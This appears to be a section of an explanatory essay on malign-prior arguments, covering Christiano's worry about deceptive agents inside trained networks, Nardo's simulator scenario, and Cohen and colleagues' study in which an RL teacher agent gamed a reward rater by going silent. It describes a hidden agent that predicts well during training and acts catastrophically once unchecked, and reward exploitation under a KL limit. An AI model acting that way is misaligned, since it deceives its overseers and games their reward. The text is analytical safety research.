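Christiano extended his argument to neural networks in 2020. He thinks that fitting a network implicitly uses the wrong prior, and that a program inside the network could improve on it by reasoning. For example, the program might ignore every hypothesis that doesn't explain the program's own existence, which would give it something like the targeting advantage. If specifying the reasoner takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the network's predictions will come from the reasoner. Similarly, the shortest programs in the python^10 example first switched to a better language.

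This version of the argument doesn't need a simulated universe. Suppose people train a network to answer informal questions in ordinary language. Christiano expects that the simplest way to answer well may be to use an agent that reasons about how people use words. He has two worries about such agents.

A neural network's prior may suit some goals better than others. An agent that only wants the number in a bank account to grow needs accurate answers to fairly simple questions, while an agent that wants people's lives to go well has to answer much harder ones. A network with the wrong prior may generalise badly on the harder questions, which would give the agent with the simpler goal an advantage.

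He also worries about deception. Agents with many different goals would all have a reason to predict well during training, so training can't easily distinguish them. If an unintended goal is easier to specify than the intended one, the network may end up containing an agent with the unintended goal. That agent could do something catastrophic once people can no longer check its predictions.

This reasoning assumes that a network's prior penalises complicated goals roughly as description length does, that an agent predicts better than a goalless program of similar complexity, and that training can find the agent. The measurements on seven-bit functions are relevant only to the first assumption, and those functions are far too small to contain an agent. Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits gives another reason to suspect that training could find one, but it also rests on unproven assumptions.

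Christiano says it is unclear how serious these problems are in practice, but he sees a reasonable chance that they will matter. He would prefer to solve them by giving the network a better prior from the start, so that no reasoner inside it can do better. In 2020 he thought this approach was plausible enough to be worth pursuing.

### A language model that imagines a simulator

Cleo Nardo described a different version of the argument in a December 2022 post that *Malign Prior Arguments* lists. Alice finds a box with a red button and asks a Solomonoff predictor whether the box makes ice cream. The box actually releases gremlins. But some programs simulate worlds where gremlins have sent another Alice a box that does make ice cream, and these programs raise the predictor's probability that Alice's box makes ice cream. Nardo gives three reasons to doubt that this version matters in practice.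 Each such program has only a tiny effect, nobody can build the predictor, and it seems suspicious that gremlins in a hypothetical universe could influence ours.

Alice could ask a language model instead. The model might estimate how likely it is that someone in her position has found an ice-cream maker. Or it might estimate what a machine would answer if it simulated every possible world and counted those with ice-cream makers. If the model predicts that gremlins would distort the machine's count, its own answer will contain the same distortion. If it predicts that they would break out of their simulation and take over the machine, it may report a probability of 99 percent. The model can reach either answer by reasoning from Christiano's argument, which takes little computation, without simulating any gremlins.

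Nardo thinks training is probably compatible with both ways of answering. But the malign result also requires the model to choose the answer that involves the machine and to conclude that gremlins would succeed. None of the text that language models learn from came from a machine that simulates every world, so a model has no obvious reason to predict what such a machine would say. Including the machine also makes the hypothesis longer. Nardo's post describes a possible failure but includes no experiment showing that it happens.

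### An agent that exploits small probabilities

Developers often train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text written by people, and then *reinforcement learning* adjusts it to earn a higher reward, such as a good score from a program that rates its answers. To prevent strange behaviour, developers penalise the adjusted model for moving too far from the original predictor. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, the average amount of evidence that a text, such as a conversation, gives that the adjusted model wrote it rather than the predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection may fail if the predictor is Bayesian.

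For any hypothesis about how trusted people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts actions that maximise the reward. The second hypothesis is a longer program because it has to describe the event and the reward and search for a good plan. If this takes 50 extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−50) of the first one's weight however much data arrives before the event, because their predictions are identical until then. An agent that may diverge from the predictor by about 50 bits over its lifetime can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly the highest possible reward, even if no person would behave that way.

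More data helps only because simple events that have never happened become rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. A malign hypothesis has to outweigh the intended one to control a prediction, whereas here a hypothesis with a tiny weight is enough, because the reward-seeking agent looks for it and amplifies it. This second hypothesis also contains its switch explicitly and doesn't need a simulated world.

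A 2024 paper tested part of this idea with Mixtral, a language model it described as nearly state of the art. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

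The agents with a limit of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and the rating program treated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agents with a limit of 10 nats did the same less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts and judged Mixtral's own better than the agents' in about 85 percent of pairs at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20 nats.

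A divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to adopt behaviour that the predictor expects once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data ignore a student's friendly remarks even that often. They attribute this mismatch to the predictor giving simple behaviour more probability than people's actual conduct justifies. They acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to test the theorem directly, and a much more capable model might behave differently. They propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, but nobody yet knows how to approximate it both well and efficiently.

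The silent teacher shows that reward training can amplify an improbable but simple pattern. However, silence is not a hidden agent that predicts well until a critical moment. None of these studies tested for a malign hypothesis of the kind Christiano describes in a trained network, and none reports one.

### Why networks may be safe from simulated worlds

A network does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol it predicts. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that, in the simplest design, a network would need s layers to run a program for s steps. Language models can do more by writing out intermediate reasoning and building on it. But even a model with 100 layers that writes a million tokens passes through only about 2^27 layers in sequence, far fewer than the 2^220 steps that the world with agents took in the invented example used to compare speed priors.

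Transformers can simulate some simple machines using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But nobody knows of a similar shortcut for computation in general, and a world where intelligent life evolves presumably contains a lot of computation that can't be skipped. A network with billions of parameters also has room for a long program, such as a detailed local model of its data, so it has little need for a short program that takes a very long time to run. This fits nostalgebraist's point that useful predictors have to favour fast programs.

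Training changes a network's parameters gradually, and each change usually has to improve the predictions. A simulated universe predicts nothing useful until its laws, starting state and output channel are all correct, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to it. This is less certain because training closely matches random sampling in small networks, and random sampling needs no such series. But finding a specific program of several hundred bits by random sampling would take an impractically large number of samples.

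These objections apply much more to Christiano's original story than to his version for networks, in which training builds an agent directly. Such an agent does not need a universe to evolve in, and it does not have to guess an output channel. The limits on computation also do not prevent a capable system from reasoning, like Matolcsi's Oracle, that it is probably in a simulation. Christiano can therefore consistently worry about agents inside networks while accepting, as he does, that the malignity of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.
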